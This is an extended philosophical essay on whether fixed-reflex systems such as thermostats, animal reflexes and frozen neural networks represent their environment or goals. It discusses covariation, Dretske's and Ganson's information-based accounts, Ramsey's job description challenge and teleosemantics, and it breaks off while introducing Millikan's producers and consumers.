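# Can a system that responds through fixed reflexes represent its environment or its goals?

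## What is a fixed-reflex system, and what would it be for one to represent something?

A bimetal thermostat is a temperature-operated switch. It contains a strip of two bonded metals that expand by different amounts as they warm, so the strip bends one way in a warm room and the other way in a cold one. Below a set temperature, say 68 degrees Fahrenheit, the bend closes an electrical contact and the furnace turns on. Above that temperature, the contact opens and the furnace turns off. The thermostat does not learn, so the same rule links temperature to switching for as long as it is in use.

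People often speak of such a device as sensing the temperature and trying to reach the one on the dial. Taken literally, this means the thermostat has representations, which are inner states that stand for something else, in this case the room's temperature and the temperature its owner wants. But Bennett observes in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* that a single kind of causal chain accounts for everything the thermostat does, and that one can describe the chain fully without mentioning beliefs or purposes. This raises the question of whether the bend of the strip stands for the room's temperature or is only a causal link between the air and the furnace. The same question arises for animal reflexes, simple robots and trained neural networks. Psychology, neuroscience and AI research all use representations to explain behaviour, yet *Intro to the Symposium*, Sprevak and Fallon's introduction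 to a collection of papers on the subject, reports little agreement about what the word means.

### Three things that go by the name of reflex

The simplest fixed reflex is a memoryless rule, a = f(s), where *s* is the system's present input and *a* is its output. The same input always yields the same output, whatever happened before. In the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) describe an agent as something that receives percepts through sensors and acts on its environment through effectors. Computer scientists call an agent that follows a memoryless rule a simple reflex agent. It finds the condition-action rule that matches its current percept and carries out that rule's action. The thermostat just described needs only one such rule, which turns the furnace on below 68 degrees and off otherwise.

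A stateful rule is also fixed, but it uses a stored state *m* as well as the input. Its two parts are a = f(s, m), which gives the output, and m′ = g(s, m), which gives the next state. The same input can therefore produce different outputs even though f and g stay the same. Many real thermostats work this way, because a furnace that switched at exactly 68 degrees would keep turning on and off. Suppose the furnace turns on below 66 degrees, turns off above 70, and stays as it was in between. The stored state is a single bit, the furnace's last setting. At 68 degrees, the furnace will be on if the room is warming up from 65 and off if the room is cooling down from 71.

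A frozen rule is one that the system learned and that no longer changes. Training a neural network adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another. An engineer then holds the weights constant and puts the network to use. Animal habits are similar. Ganson notes in *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* that habits persist without the rewards that first built them. A frozen rule can be memoryless, as in an image classifier that labels each picture without regard to the one before, or stateful, as in a network that carries some of its activity from one step to the next.

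In all these cases, "fixed" describes the rule that maps inputs to outputs, and different internal processes can carry out the same rule. Consider two route-finders for a town with 100 road junctions. Each takes a starting point and a destination and returns the first turn to make. One looks up the answer in a table of all 9,900 possible journeys, while the other searches a map of the town afresh each time. If they always return the same answers, they compute the same memoryless f, yet a philosopher who denies that a thermostat has representations may well find one in the second route-finder. So the fact that a system's responses are fixed doesn't settle whether it represents anything. Even the textbook simple reflex agent turns the raw percept into a description of the current situation before applying any rule.

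Philosophers have mostly argued about something narrower than a fixed-reflex system, called a receptor or detector. Artiga, in *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, defines detectors by their place in a system, where a particular kind of stimulus activates them and they produce a particular kind of effect. They also tend to be innate. One of Artiga's examples is the cricket *Gryllus bimaculatus*, which bats hunt by echolocation. Each of its ears has 60 to 70 auditory receptors, about a quarter of which respond mainly to high frequencies, including ultrasound. These excite a nerve cell called AN2, and when AN2 fires, the cricket steers away. The path from ultrasound to swerve is short and reliable. A neural network with many layers between input and output contains states with much more varied causes and effects, so conclusions about detectors do not automatically apply to it.

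A few other systems come up repeatedly in debates about fixed reflexes. In the pupillary light reflex, signals from light-sensitive cells in the eye narrow the pupil in bright light and widen it in dim light. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined toy vehicles with two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side, so that the vehicle turns towards a lamp. James Watt's governor kept a steam engine's speed steady with spinning weighted arms, which rose as the engine sped up and, through a linkage, partly closed the steam valve. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built mobile robots from layers of simple sensor-to-motor routines, with no central map of their surroundings. The last example is the frozen neural network, whose path from input to output is the longest and hardest to interpret.

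### Vehicle, target and content

A claim that something represents has several parts. The vehicle is the physical state that does the representing, the target is the thing it represents, and the content is how the vehicle represents the target as being. If the thermostat represents anything about the room, the vehicle is the bend of the strip and the target is the room's temperature. The content might be that the room is at 64 degrees, or only that it is colder than the setting.

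Anything with content has a condition under which it is correct. Suppose that someone mounts the thermostat above a radiator, so that its metal strip is at 72 degrees while the room is at 60. If the strip's bend has the content that the room is at 72 degrees, it is wrong. If its content concerns only the metal's own temperature, it is correct. If it has no content, it cannot be wrong. Representation requires the possibility of error. Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, a book on how cognitive science uses the notion of representation, argues that if a theorist offered a technical sense of "representation" that allowed no misrepresentation, we would conclude that the states in question were not representing.

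The candidate vehicle is easy to identify in a thermostat but not in a neural network. In one of the papers that Sprevak and Fallon introduce, Fintan Mallory discusses large language models, the networks behind chatbots, and warns against identifying the vehicle with any single kind of component, whether individual units, patterns of activation or regions in the space of possible activations.

If the setting of the thermostat's dial has content, the content is something like "bring the room to 68 degrees" rather than a description of the room. Philosophers distinguish descriptive representation, which presents things as being a certain way and can be true or false, from directive representation, which specifies what to do or bring about and can be satisfied or unsatisfied. A blueprint is directive when a builder works from it, and so are the painted footprints on the floor of an airport body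 scanner. *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward 2026) gives both examples. It also makes a similar distinction among states that may or may not be representations, between those that carry information about the world and those that shape what a system does. Some states do both, such as the bend of the strip, which varies with temperature and also works the switch. Whether a reflex system represents its environment is a question about descriptive representation, and whether it represents its goals is a question about directive representation. A system could have one kind of representation without the other.

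### The job description challenge

It is easy to confuse the question of what makes a physical state function as a representation with the question of what gives it its particular content. Ramsey separates them with the example of a compass. The needle's content is magnetic north because its position reliably depends on magnetic north. But someone could understand the magnetism perfectly without knowing that anyone uses a compass to find their way, and it is this use that makes the needle a representation. In a later paper, *Untangling two questions about mental representation*, Ramsey (2016) adds that some theories philosophers treat as rivals may be answering different questions, in which case they could all be right.

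The bend in the thermostat's metal strip varies with the temperature, which might help to specify what the bend represents, if it represents anything. But this variation alone does not give the bend the job of representing. Ramsey calls the task of specifying such a job the job description challenge. Meeting it requires explaining, in causal or computational terms, what a state does in a system that makes it serve as a representation there, and how the state's content bears on what it does.

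The difficulty is that familiar representations, such as a compass or a wall thermometer, represent something for the person who reads them. In a thermostat, no reader sits between the strip and the furnace, and adding one would not help. Daniel Dennett explains why in a passage that Ramsey quotes: if every representation needs an interpreter with beliefs and goals of its own, then a theory that explains the mind by inner representations needs an inner interpreter, whose mind needs explaining in turn. So the job that makes something a representation has to be one that a mechanism can do, and it must also be recognisable as representing. Ramsey compares a biologist who reports having found a pump but, when asked how it pumps, replies that it absorbs a certain chemical, which sounds more like what a sponge does.

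Most proposed criteria fail because they count too many things as representations. The computer scientist Allen Newell suggested that X designates Y, relative to some process, if the process takes X as input and its behaviour then depends on Y. Ramsey replies that his digestion sometimes takes in a cold beer, and what it does next depends on whether he has eaten, yet the beer does not designate his earlier meal. The bend of the strip also meets Newell's criterion, since the furnace switch takes the bend as input and its behaviour depends on the temperature of the room, but meeting so permissive a criterion does not show that the bend represents the temperature. A criterion can also exclude too much. If representing required language, a rat's memory of a maze would not count, which few psychologists would accept. Ward calls the demand to avoid both faults the Goldilocks Constraint and applies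 it to directive states as well. The heart's contractions reliably send oxygen round the body, but it would be odd to say that the heart commands the blood to deliver it.

Ramsey asks whether describing a system as representing something helps explain how it works. The mere possibility of such a description proves nothing, because almost anything can be described that way, even a rock, as acting on a belief that it ought to stay put. The possibility of leaving representation out proves nothing either, because any physical system, including a person, can be described in the language of physics. Ramsey admits that answering his question takes a judgement call, guided by the ordinary idea of representation. Robert Rupert, whose objection Ward reports, holds that a scientific posit need not match ordinary usage at all. In defence, Ramsey imagines a "representational theory of disease" whose representations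 turn out to be viruses and bacteria behaving as they normally do. Calling these germs representations would add nothing to what they already explain. This seems right as far as it goes, though it leaves room for a scientific notion that overlaps with the ordinary one only in part.

### Liberal and demanding views

Artiga, in *Liberal Representationalism*, named the permissive view of what a state must do to count as a representation. On this liberal view, states that drive inflexible responses can be genuine representations, even in very simple creatures. Candidates include states in bacteria that steer by the Earth's magnetic field and in the Venus flytrap, which shuts when an insect touches its trigger hairs. In his later defence of the view, Artiga argues that many detectors, though not all, have what we expect of representations in general: ascribing content to them helps to explain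 behaviour and guides research, and the content can be false. He denies that they are marginal cases, disagreeing with Ruth Millikan, who said that they are representations "in the way zero is a number".

Many defenders of the demanding view require a state to be decoupled from the stimulus, which means that it can play its part in behaviour without depending on one specific stimulus condition. Others require perceptual constancy, the capacity to register a thing as the same even when its effects on the senses vary, or an inner model. Ramsey takes the demanding view and regards receptors as relays or causal mediators, which need not represent anything.

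Both camps agree that carrying information is not enough to make something a representation. Ganson points out that in a typical case every link between stimulus and response carries some information about the environment, so a liberal also has to say what sets a representation apart. The two camps disagree about the pupil reflex. Suppose that only light intensity at the eye triggers it. A demanding theorist says that the signal from the eye causes the change in the pupil and that the information it carries explains nothing. A liberal such as Ganson says that the signal's function is to convey how bright the light is, and that the reflex serves the animal well because the signal performs that function.

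That is partly a dispute about what explains behaviour. Dretske, whose argument Ganson describes in order to answer it, compared predators that have learned to avoid brightly coloured prey with predators born avoiding it. An insect-eater can learn from stings to leave wasps alone, but some poison dart frogs are so deadly that no predator survives to learn, so the aversion has to evolve by natural selection. If the dangerous animals disappeared and only harmless mimics with the same colours remained, a learned aversion would usually fade once the colour stopped predicting harm, while an inborn one would continue unchanged. Dretske concluded that information plays no part in producing the inborn response, because the response persists even when the colour no longer carries information about danger.

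Ganson accepts the facts but argues that, although information may not explain why the predator turns away, it does explain why turning away succeeds. If nine in ten brightly coloured animals are poisonous, the predator is right to avoid them nine times in ten. If only one in ten is poisonous, it misses a meal nine times in ten, even though every step from eye to muscle is the same. This is a good reason to think that information matters to the biology of reflexes. It is less clear that it shows anything about the predator's internal state, which has the same effects in both habitats. A theorist with stricter criteria for representation can attribute the whole difference to the prey. Schulte (2019), in *Challenging Liberal Representationalism*, maintains that Artiga's arguments also fail to answer the real explanatory challenge to the liberal view.

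The choice also affects prediction. Ward holds that ascribing content to a state is useful because it marks the state as helping to keep something constant while conditions vary. Ascribing content in this demanding sense is therefore a prediction. If a state of a thermostat represented the room's temperature in this sense, one would expect it to stay roughly accurate when sunlight fell on the casing. A bimetal strip does not, because the sunlight warms it. A liberal can say that the strip represents the room's temperature and misrepresents it in sunlight, but then one can't predict how the device will behave in the sun from the word "represents" and has to look at the metal.

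The same ambiguity affects claims about a frozen network. Saying that one of its states represents pedestrians might mean only that training kept the state because it correlated with pedestrians in the training pictures, or it might mean that the state will correlate with them at night and in the rain. Evidence for the weaker claim is not evidence for the stronger one. In a paper that Sprevak and Fallon summarise, John Krakauer and Ramsey make a related point about brains. They argue that accounts that use causal mediators explain and predict as well as those that posit neural representations, and that positing a representation should require stronger evidence, such as showing how later stages of computation use the state.

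## Does an inner state represent whatever it varies with?

The simplest criterion for representation is covariation, a regular statistical link between an inner state and something outside the system. Much of brain science uses this criterion or something close to it. Researchers say a cell in the visual cortex represents edges because it responds more to edges than to other patterns. *What are we talking about?*, an article by scientists who disagree about the term "representation", puts simple correlation at one end of the term's range of uses and a full offline model of the world at the other. If covariation is enough, the bend in the thermostat's strip represents the cold, because the strip bends as the room cools. Researchers can measure covariation exactly, so this criterion is easier to test than most.

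### How much information a bent strip carries

In the usual analysis, which Ganson adopts, one thing carries information about another when it changes the other's probability. Suppose that the room is cold half the time, and that the strip closes the contact 90% of the time when the room is cold and leaves it open 90% of the time when the room is warm. A closed contact then raises the probability that the room is cold from 50% to 90%, and an open contact lowers it from 50% to 10%. In Brian Skyrms's version of the analysis, which Ganson calls the canonical one, the informational content of each position is a list of the probability changes it makes, with their size and direction.

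Mutual information sums up the changes in a single number. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If something has two possible values and one of them has probability *p*, its entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

An even chance has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certainty has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between the room and the strip is the amount by which knowing the strip's position reduces uncertainty about the room:

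I(room; strip) = H(0.5) − H(0.9) ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

This is an average over the changes in probability. Nine times in ten, the strip's position makes the room's true condition 1.8 times as probable as before, which counts as log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits. One time in ten, it makes the true condition a fifth as probable, which counts as −2.32 bits. The weighted average is again 0.53 bits.

Suppose someone screws a second bimetal strip to the wall beside the thermostat and connects it to nothing. It bends with the temperature just as the first one does, so it carries the same 0.53 bits. If the working strip were in a stuffy casing and the spare in open air, the spare might be right 95% of the time and carry 0.71 bits. Yet unless a person reads it, the spare strip is only a piece of metal on a wall. If it represents the room's temperature, so does every nail in the wall, since nails also expand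 when they warm up.

Mutual information differs from representation in other ways. It is symmetrical, so the room carries 0.53 bits about the strip, although nobody thinks that the room represents the strip. The strip also carries information about things correlated with the room. If there is frost outside half the time, and frost and a cold room go together 80% of the time, then the strip carries about 0.17 bits about the frost, provided that its errors are unrelated to the weather. A strip fitted backwards, which is wrong 90% of the time, carries exactly as much information as one that is right 90% of the time, because anyone who knew about the fault could reverse the reading. But the furnace would still usually heat warm rooms and not cold ones. As Ganson notes, information in this sense cannot be incorrect, and most theories that build on it add biological function to allow for error.

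Equating knowledge with mutual information raises a further difficulty. Suppose a device records the temperature of every room in a house for a year, and an engineer works out from the record that one radiator is failing. Her conclusion contains no information about the house that was not already in the record, because no computation on a record can increase the record's mutual information with what it records (a theorem called the data-processing inequality). Measured in bits, the unread record would therefore contain at least as much knowledge of the house as her conclusion. The engineer has gained the information in a form she can act on, which mutual information does not measure.

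### Receptors as links in a causal chain

Some of these problems go away if the criterion requires causation and not just correlation. The room's temperature bends the spare strip, but the strip has no effect on the room, so the symmetry disappears. *Representation Re-construed*, a reply to Ramsey, describes the resulting criterion, under which a state represents a condition if that condition regularly and reliably causes the state. This is the receptor notion of representation. In *The receptor notion and its problems*, a book chapter, Ramsey (2007) finds versions of it in neuroscience, animal behaviour research and connectionism, which models mental abilities with networks of simple units. He argues that the notion is of no use to cognitive science.

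Ramsey's argument is a reductio. Fire regularly causes smoke, and water and oxygen regularly cause iron to rust, so on the receptor notion smoke represents fire and rust represents damp air. A defender could reply that smoke and rust have no function within a larger system, but the firing pin of a gun does have one. The designer put it there so that pressing the trigger moves the pin, which fires the bullet. The pin carries a great deal of information, because its movement makes it almost certain that someone has pressed the trigger. But in a phrase of Ramsey's that Ganson quotes, this information "is not relevant to the job it performs", which is only to pass the push along. Ramsey thinks a receptor in a nervous system does the same kind of job, however reliable its link to the stimulus.

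The immune system contains mechanisms of this kind too. Some white blood cells carry a protein that binds to a molecule in the outer membrane of certain bacteria, and the binding sets off inflammation. The response is reliable, it evolved, and it helps keep the animal alive. Immunologists even call the protein a receptor. But the chemistry explains how the bacteria lead to inflammation, and it is hard to see what saying that the protein represents the bacteria would add. If the chemical explanation is complete, a defender of the receptor notion has to say what a similar explanation of a nerve cell would leave out.

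Ramsey came to the problem as a graduate student in San Diego in the mid-1980s, when connectionism was new. In *Representation Reconsidered* he recalls asking how the units of a neural network functioned as representations. A typical reply was "what else could they be doing?" He answers that they could be relaying causes. He does not think this makes the theories false. Many of them might work well without the word "representation", and he regards it as an open empirical question whether the brain uses representations at all.

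If, as Rupert objects, a scientific term need not match ordinary usage, scientists could define "representation" as reliable causation and accept that firing pins represent trigger presses. But scientists don't accept this. *Representation Re-construed* argues that they would if cognitive scientists really followed the receptor notion, so Ramsey must have left something out of his description of their practice. The paper proposes that scientists ascribe representations only to things that they see as organisms. Seeing something as an organism means attributing goals and behaviour to it, and believing that the behaviour promotes the goals and that the thing contains mechanisms that produce the behaviour. It does not require believing that the thing is alive. On this "organism-receptor" account, a state represents a condition if the condition reliably causes it and the state is a working part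 of a mechanism that produces an organism's behaviour.

The added requirement also narrows down what a state represents. Certain cells in a frog's visual system fire for both passing flies and moving pellets, so on the bare receptor notion they represent flies-or-pellets. Once we attribute to the frog the goal of eating, we have a reason to describe the cells as detecting small insects, because flies are food. The cells can also be described as consuming glucose whenever they fire, but when we say what they represent, we pick out the description that matters for explaining the frog's behaviour.

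The account gives sensible results for several of the cases so far. The spare strip on the wall represents nothing because it belongs to no mechanism that produces behaviour, and the firing pin represents nothing because people do not see guns as having goals of their own. Herbert, a robot that wandered round a laboratory at MIT in the 1980s collecting soda cans, is a borderline case, since people differ in how willing they are to treat it as an animal. The immune protein is a harder case because it belongs to an organism and serves the organism's goals, so the account can exclude it only by denying that inflammation is behaviour. That may be right, but the paper concedes that there has been little serious work on what counts as behaviour in cognitive science.

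More importantly, the organism-receptor account describes when scientists call a state a representation. It is explicitly not meant to separate states that really represent from those that do not. Someone who sees a thermostat as a creature that wants a warm room will say that the strip represents the temperature, and someone who sees it as a switch will not. The account explains their disagreement well, but it gives neither of them a reason to change their mind.

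### Dretske: recruiting a state for what it indicates

Fred Dretske, whose 1988 theory Ganson sets out and then amends, looked for the difference in the system's history. On his account, an inner state must meet three conditions to represent something outside the system. It must carry information about that thing, as even the spare strip does. It must help control what the system does, as the thermostat's strip does by working the furnace. And it must have acquired that control because of the information it carries. Suppose an electrician who has run out of wire bridges a gap in a lamp's circuit with a bimetal strip. In cold weather the strip bends away from the terminal and the lamp goes out. The strip carries information about the temperature and controls the lamp, but it represents nothing, because the electrician chose it only to conduct electricity.

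Dretske calls this way of acquiring control recruitment. The designer of a thermostat recruits the strip to switch the furnace because it is suited to carry information about the room's temperature. Learning can also recruit a state. After an insect-eating bird has been stung a few times, the visual state that yellow and black stripes produce in it comes to trigger avoidance because stripes have accompanied stings. Natural selection can do the same over many generations by favouring animals in which a useful indicator already controls the right response.

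Ramsey objects that something can be given a job because it changes probabilities, even though its job is not to carry information. He imagines someone planting a tree in a particular spot because a tree there makes it more likely that the porch will be shaded on sunny afternoons. Nobody would say that the tree informs anyone about shade. This example is weaker than the firing pin, because the tree casts the shade, whereas an inner state that indicates stinging insects does not produce the sting. Dretske could require that the recruited state indicate something it does not cause. That would exclude the tree but not the pin, which does not cause the trigger press. The pin reliably indicates the press, and a gunsmith who wants the gun to fire when and only when someone presses the trigger needs a part that does so.

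Dretske argues that if the information in a state explains a piece of behaviour, then removing the information while leaving the state physically the same should change the behaviour. Replacing dangerous animals with harmless mimics removes the information from a bird's aversion to them. If the bird learned the aversion, it catches a few mimics by chance, finds them edible and gradually stops avoiding them. An inborn aversion, such as the one to deadly frogs, continues unchanged, so Dretske concludes that its information does not explain the behaviour.

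Information explains why the inborn response exists, since ancestors that turned away from the frogs survived because the colour went with poison. Dretske and Ganson both accept this. But it explains only how the state came to be connected to the muscles. A predator today turns away because that connection already exists, and the connection works the same whatever the colour now indicates.

The contrast with learning is less sharp than it first appears. On the first day after the swap, the bird that learned from stings avoids the mimics just as reliably as a predator born with its aversion. Its behaviour changes only later, when feedback alters the connection. The learning process is sensitive to information, and a system loses that sensitivity when it stops learning. Ganson notes that habits are an exception to Dretske's contrast for this reason. A neural network with frozen weights is in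 the same position. Training connected its inner states to its outputs because of correlations in the training data, so it satisfies the recruitment condition. Once an engineer fixes the weights, the network's output for a given input stays the same even if those correlations no longer hold. If Dretske's argument shows that information is idle in an inborn reflex, it seems to show the same for a frozen network in use.

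### Ganson: information explains success

Ganson replies that information explains why the inborn response succeeds, even if it doesn't explain why the response occurs. This reply depends on separating a causal chain from an informational one. In the causal chain, bright skin affects the predator's eye, the eye triggers the muscles, and the predator turns away. Poison is not part of this chain, because it has no effect on the eye. But turning away is useful only if the prey is poisonous. The informational chain connects the response to the poison through a correlation between poison and colour, which a visual state passes on. We can therefore change the information without changing the causal chain, by varying how often bright animals are poisonous, and see whether success changes with it.

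Suppose harmless mimics multiply until the share of bright animals that are poisonous (honest signallers) falls from 80% to 20%. A predator that avoids every bright animal used to be right in 80 of every 100 encounters and is now right in 20, so the same behaviour succeeds only a quarter as often.

Flower growers carry out an intervention of this sort every year when they use artificial light to make plants flower out of season. Plants time their flowering by the length of the night, using receptors that respond to the return of daylight. The artificial light sets off the receptors and the plant flowers as usual, but the timing of the light no longer indicates the season. Ganson also describes molluscs that close their shells when a shadow falls on them. In a habitat without predators, the reflex would still work, but nearly every closure would be a false alarm. He contrasts these cases with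 the gun, whose firing pin does its job whenever it links the press to the shot, whether or not it correlates with anything further away.

Ganson measures success by the share of avoided animals that are poisonous, but this share can stay the same when the information disappears. Information is a change in probability, so it depends on the dull animals as well as the bright ones. The table compares four habitats. In each, half of the animals are bright, and the predator's one fixed reflex is to avoid bright animals and attack dull ones. A choice is correct if the predator avoids a poisonous animal or attacks a harmless one.

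| Habitat | Bright animals that are poisonous | Dull animals that are poisonous | Information colour carries about poison | Correct choices with the reflex | Correct choices with the best rule that ignores colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest signals | 80% | 20% | 0.28 bits | 80% | 50% |
| Mostly mimics | 20% | 20% | 0 | 50% | 80% (attack everything) |
| Poison everywhere | 80% | 80% | 0 | 50% | 80% (avoid everything) |
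| Reversed signals | 20% | 80% | 0.28 bits | 20% | 50% |

Where poison is equally common among animals of every colour, colour carries no information about it, yet 80% of the animals the predator avoids are poisonous, the same as with honest signals. By Ganson's measure, the avoidance is equally successful in both cases. A better measure is whether the predator does better by responding to colour than by ignoring it, which it does only with honest signals. In general, a rule that responds to a signal can beat the best rule that ignores it only if the signal carries some information. Reversed signals do carry information, but the reflex uses it the wrong way round. Ganson's paper provides a basis for the better measure, since he later asks why an animal benefits from making its behaviour depend on signals at all.

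Whether an aversion is useful also depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose an animal gains 1 unit from a harmless meal and loses 10 from a poisonous one. If 20% of bright animals are poisonous, the average result of eating one is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so it is better to avoid them. This holds as long as more than 1 in 11 is poisonous. An inborn aversion can therefore serve an animal well while being wrong most of the time, and the share of correct choices is only a rough guide to biological success.

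With these corrections, the argument establishes that information explains why some reflexes succeed, but it leaves open whether their success is the right thing to explain. In Ganson's favour, we often use representations to explain success. If one walker reaches the station and another gets lost, it helps to know that the first had an accurate map. Biologists explain reflexes in a similar way. Moths have inborn responses to the calls of hunting bats, and some tiger moths respond with ultrasonic clicks that jam the bats' echolocation. Researchers in sensory ecology, which studies how animals get and use information, describe this as a contest over information. Ganson argues that anyone who denies that the information helps explain the moths' success has to say that these researchers are mistaken. This slightly overstates the conflict, because an opponent can agree that the moths use information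 and deny only that using it amounts to representing.

Ramsey's gun shows the problem with relying on success alone. Suppose someone fixes the gun to a tree and runs a wire from the trigger across a path, to shoot foxes. The gun now succeeds only if pulls on the wire coincide with the presence of foxes. If the foxes leave and hikers arrive, the pin moves and the gun fires as before, but it shoots hikers. The pin therefore meets Ganson's test, because it passes information about foxes on to the bullet, and we can change that information without changing the pin's causal role. Yet the pin does the same thing as when a person held the gun. A liberal can consistently accept that the pin has become a representation because its job has changed. But then "represents" describes the pin's place in a wider arrangement that includes foxes and a path, and adds nothing to our understanding of the mechanism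 inside the gun. Ganson restricts his claim to receptors in living things, which excludes the pin, but the test itself does not justify the restriction.

Ganson's test also doesn't apply to some of the reflexes that started the debate. In the pupil reflex, the size of the pupil has to suit the brightness of the light at the eye, and that brightness is itself the stimulus. It doesn't stand in for anything further away, so there is no correlation to break. The same is true of the reflex that tightens muscles in the middle ear to protect the inner ear from loud noise. Ganson recognises this and argues instead that all these reflexes have the same structure, in which a sender takes in the stimulus and a receiver acts on the sender's signal, and that treating every such signal as carrying information gives one account of why they all work. This appeal to simplicity is reasonable, but it is much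 weaker than the case of the frogs, because the information in the pupil reflex can't be changed without also changing the causal chain. The thermostat is closer to the frogs than to the pupil. Its metal strip reacts to its own temperature, but its job is to keep the room warm, and moving the thermostat above a radiator breaks the link between the strip's temperature and the room's.

### What neuroscientists look for

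Neuroscientists look for more than covariation before they claim to have found a representation. In *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) write that researchers try to show that a neural response is sensitive to the feature it supposedly represents, specific to that feature, invariant to other features, and functional, meaning that the brain uses the response downstream. A cell that represents faces, for example, should change its activity when a face appears, but should not respond in the same way to houses. Its response should not vary with the lighting, and later stages of processing should depend on that response. Pohl and colleagues express all four criteria in terms of information theory so that researchers can compare results from different methods of analysis. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) applies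 the same criteria to claims about how the brain represents uncertainty. The group revised the framework in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, published in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* in 2026.

These requirements exclude the spare strip, which nothing uses. They also count somewhat against the strip in the thermostat, which sunlight can bend as easily as a warm room can. The firing pin is excluded only because it is not in a brain. It would otherwise meet the requirements well, since it moves when someone presses the trigger and for hardly anything else, the weather doesn't affect it, and the gun depends on it.

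Sprevak and Fallon report that Krakauer and Ramsey direct their case for causal mediators at Pohl and colleagues, among others. For simple reflexes, their claim that mediators explain and predict behavior as well as representations do seems correct. Someone who knows how brightness affects firing in the optic nerve, and how that firing affects the muscles of the iris, can predict the size of the pupil in any light. Adding that the firing represents brightness does not improve the prediction. Even the success of the frog-avoiding predator can be explained by a causal account of the reflex and a count of how many bright animals are poisonous. Ganson would call this an explanation by information, but a mediator theorist can state the same two facts without using the word "information".

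There may still be practical reasons to talk about representation. The Brains Blog's *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) points out that many physical steps lie between an object and the activity of a cell in the visual cortex, and that neuroscientists usually skip them and relate the cell directly to the object. Saying that the cell represents the object is a convenient way to justify this. The post compares it to the biologist Ernst Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes. That is a good reason for a working scientist to keep the word, but it does not show that the cell does anything a mediator could not do. A mediator theorist can also study how distant objects affect cells and ignore the steps between.

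Showing that a state is a mediator is not easy either. *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question* (2019) considers a stimulus *s*, a neural response *r* and a behaviour *b*. If the stimulus affects behaviour only through that response, one can calculate the effect of the response on the behaviour as

effect of r on b = cov(s, b) / cov(s, r),

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. Suppose that each step up in brightness adds 5 spikes per second to a nerve's activity and narrows the pupil by 0.2 mm. Each extra spike per second then narrows the pupil by 0.04 mm. If brightness also reaches the pupil by way of cells that nobody is recording, the figure is wrong, and brains are full of unrecorded cells. The paper argues that the experiments popular in neuroscience do not reveal causal chains at all. So a claim that some response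 is a causal mediator needs much the same evidence as Pohl and colleagues' requirement that the response be functional. On that point the two sides differ less about what to measure than about what to call a state that passes.

Aizawa argues in *Evidence for Representation* that scientists can infer representations from behaviour that is hard to explain without them, as well as from covariation. Edward Tolman, for example, studied how rats found their way through mazes and proposed in 1948 that they have cognitive maps. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky recorded from cells in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and took them to represent a rat's position and orientation. The rats' behaviour had given a reason to expect a representation before anyone measured a correlation. Simple reflexes rarely offer evidence of this kind. The narrowing of a pupil in bright light can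 be explained without an inner map, so covariation and use remain the main evidence for a representation.

Some philosophers prefer to define "representation" loosely. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, answer Ramsey that nobody yet knows which properties of the brain will explain cognition, so it is too early to rule out mere detectors as representations. The risk is that people will confuse one meaning with another. In a discussion published by The Transmitter (2025), Rosa Cao said that neuroscientists could keep using "representation" for states that have little to do with mental representation, as long as nobody treated a finding about such states as an explanation of the mind. Edouard Machery replied that neuroscientists do keep the two uses separate. Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, rejects the suggestion that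 experimenters simply observe representations in the laboratory. The examples in this section support her. An experimenter can measure the 0.53 bits in a strip of metal, but the measurement is the same whether the strip controls a furnace or hangs unused on the wall.

The strip in the thermostat is unlikely to meet Krakauer and Ramsey's stricter standard, which looks at how later computations use a state, because only one switch uses the bend and that switch can only open or close. A state in the middle of a frozen neural network might meet the standard if later layers combine the state with others in a computation that depends on what it indicates. To show this, a researcher would have to trace what those layers do with the state, because a correlation between the state and an input feature would not be enough.

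## Can a fixed response get the world wrong?

A radiator can warm a thermostat's metal strip while the room stays cold. If a state represents whatever causes it, the strip's bend correctly represents warm metal, because warm metal caused it. This conflicts with a natural description of the case, which is that the bend misrepresents the room's temperature.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who glimpses a small fox and believes she has seen a cat. On the crudest causal theory, a state represents cats only if cats always cause it. A fox caused Joan's belief, so its content must be "a cat or a small fox", which is true of what she saw. Any other animal that fools her is added to the content in the same way. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the content.

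We cannot explain how a fixed response gets the world wrong by saying that the state behind it represents its usual cause. Suppose a mouse bolts whenever a shadow passes over it, and clouds cast 19 of every 20 shadows while hawks cast the rest. If the state that makes the mouse bolt represents its usual cause, it represents clouds and is wrong only when a hawk casts the shadow. This puts the error in the wrong cases, since mice have the reflex because of hawks.

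Biological function supplies a better standard. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Most philosophers in this debate hold that a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its type did that led natural selection to keep the type. Teleosemantics is a family of theories that use such functions to explain how representations can be correct or incorrect. Bolting saved earlier mice from hawks, so a state that makes a mouse bolt from a cloud is a false alarm.

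A trait need not usually perform its function. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) gives the example of the eyeblink reflex, which may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye. Teleosemantics therefore allows a state to be wrong most of the time, which no theory based on the state's usual causes can do.

### Producers and consumers

In Millikan's version of teleosemantics, every representation has a producer that makes it and a consumer that responds to it. Natural selection or learning must have shaped the two to work together. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive for cover. The slapping beaver is the producer and the diving beavers are the consumers. In a cricket, the producer is part of the hearing system and the consumer is the motor system that steers the insect away from bats.

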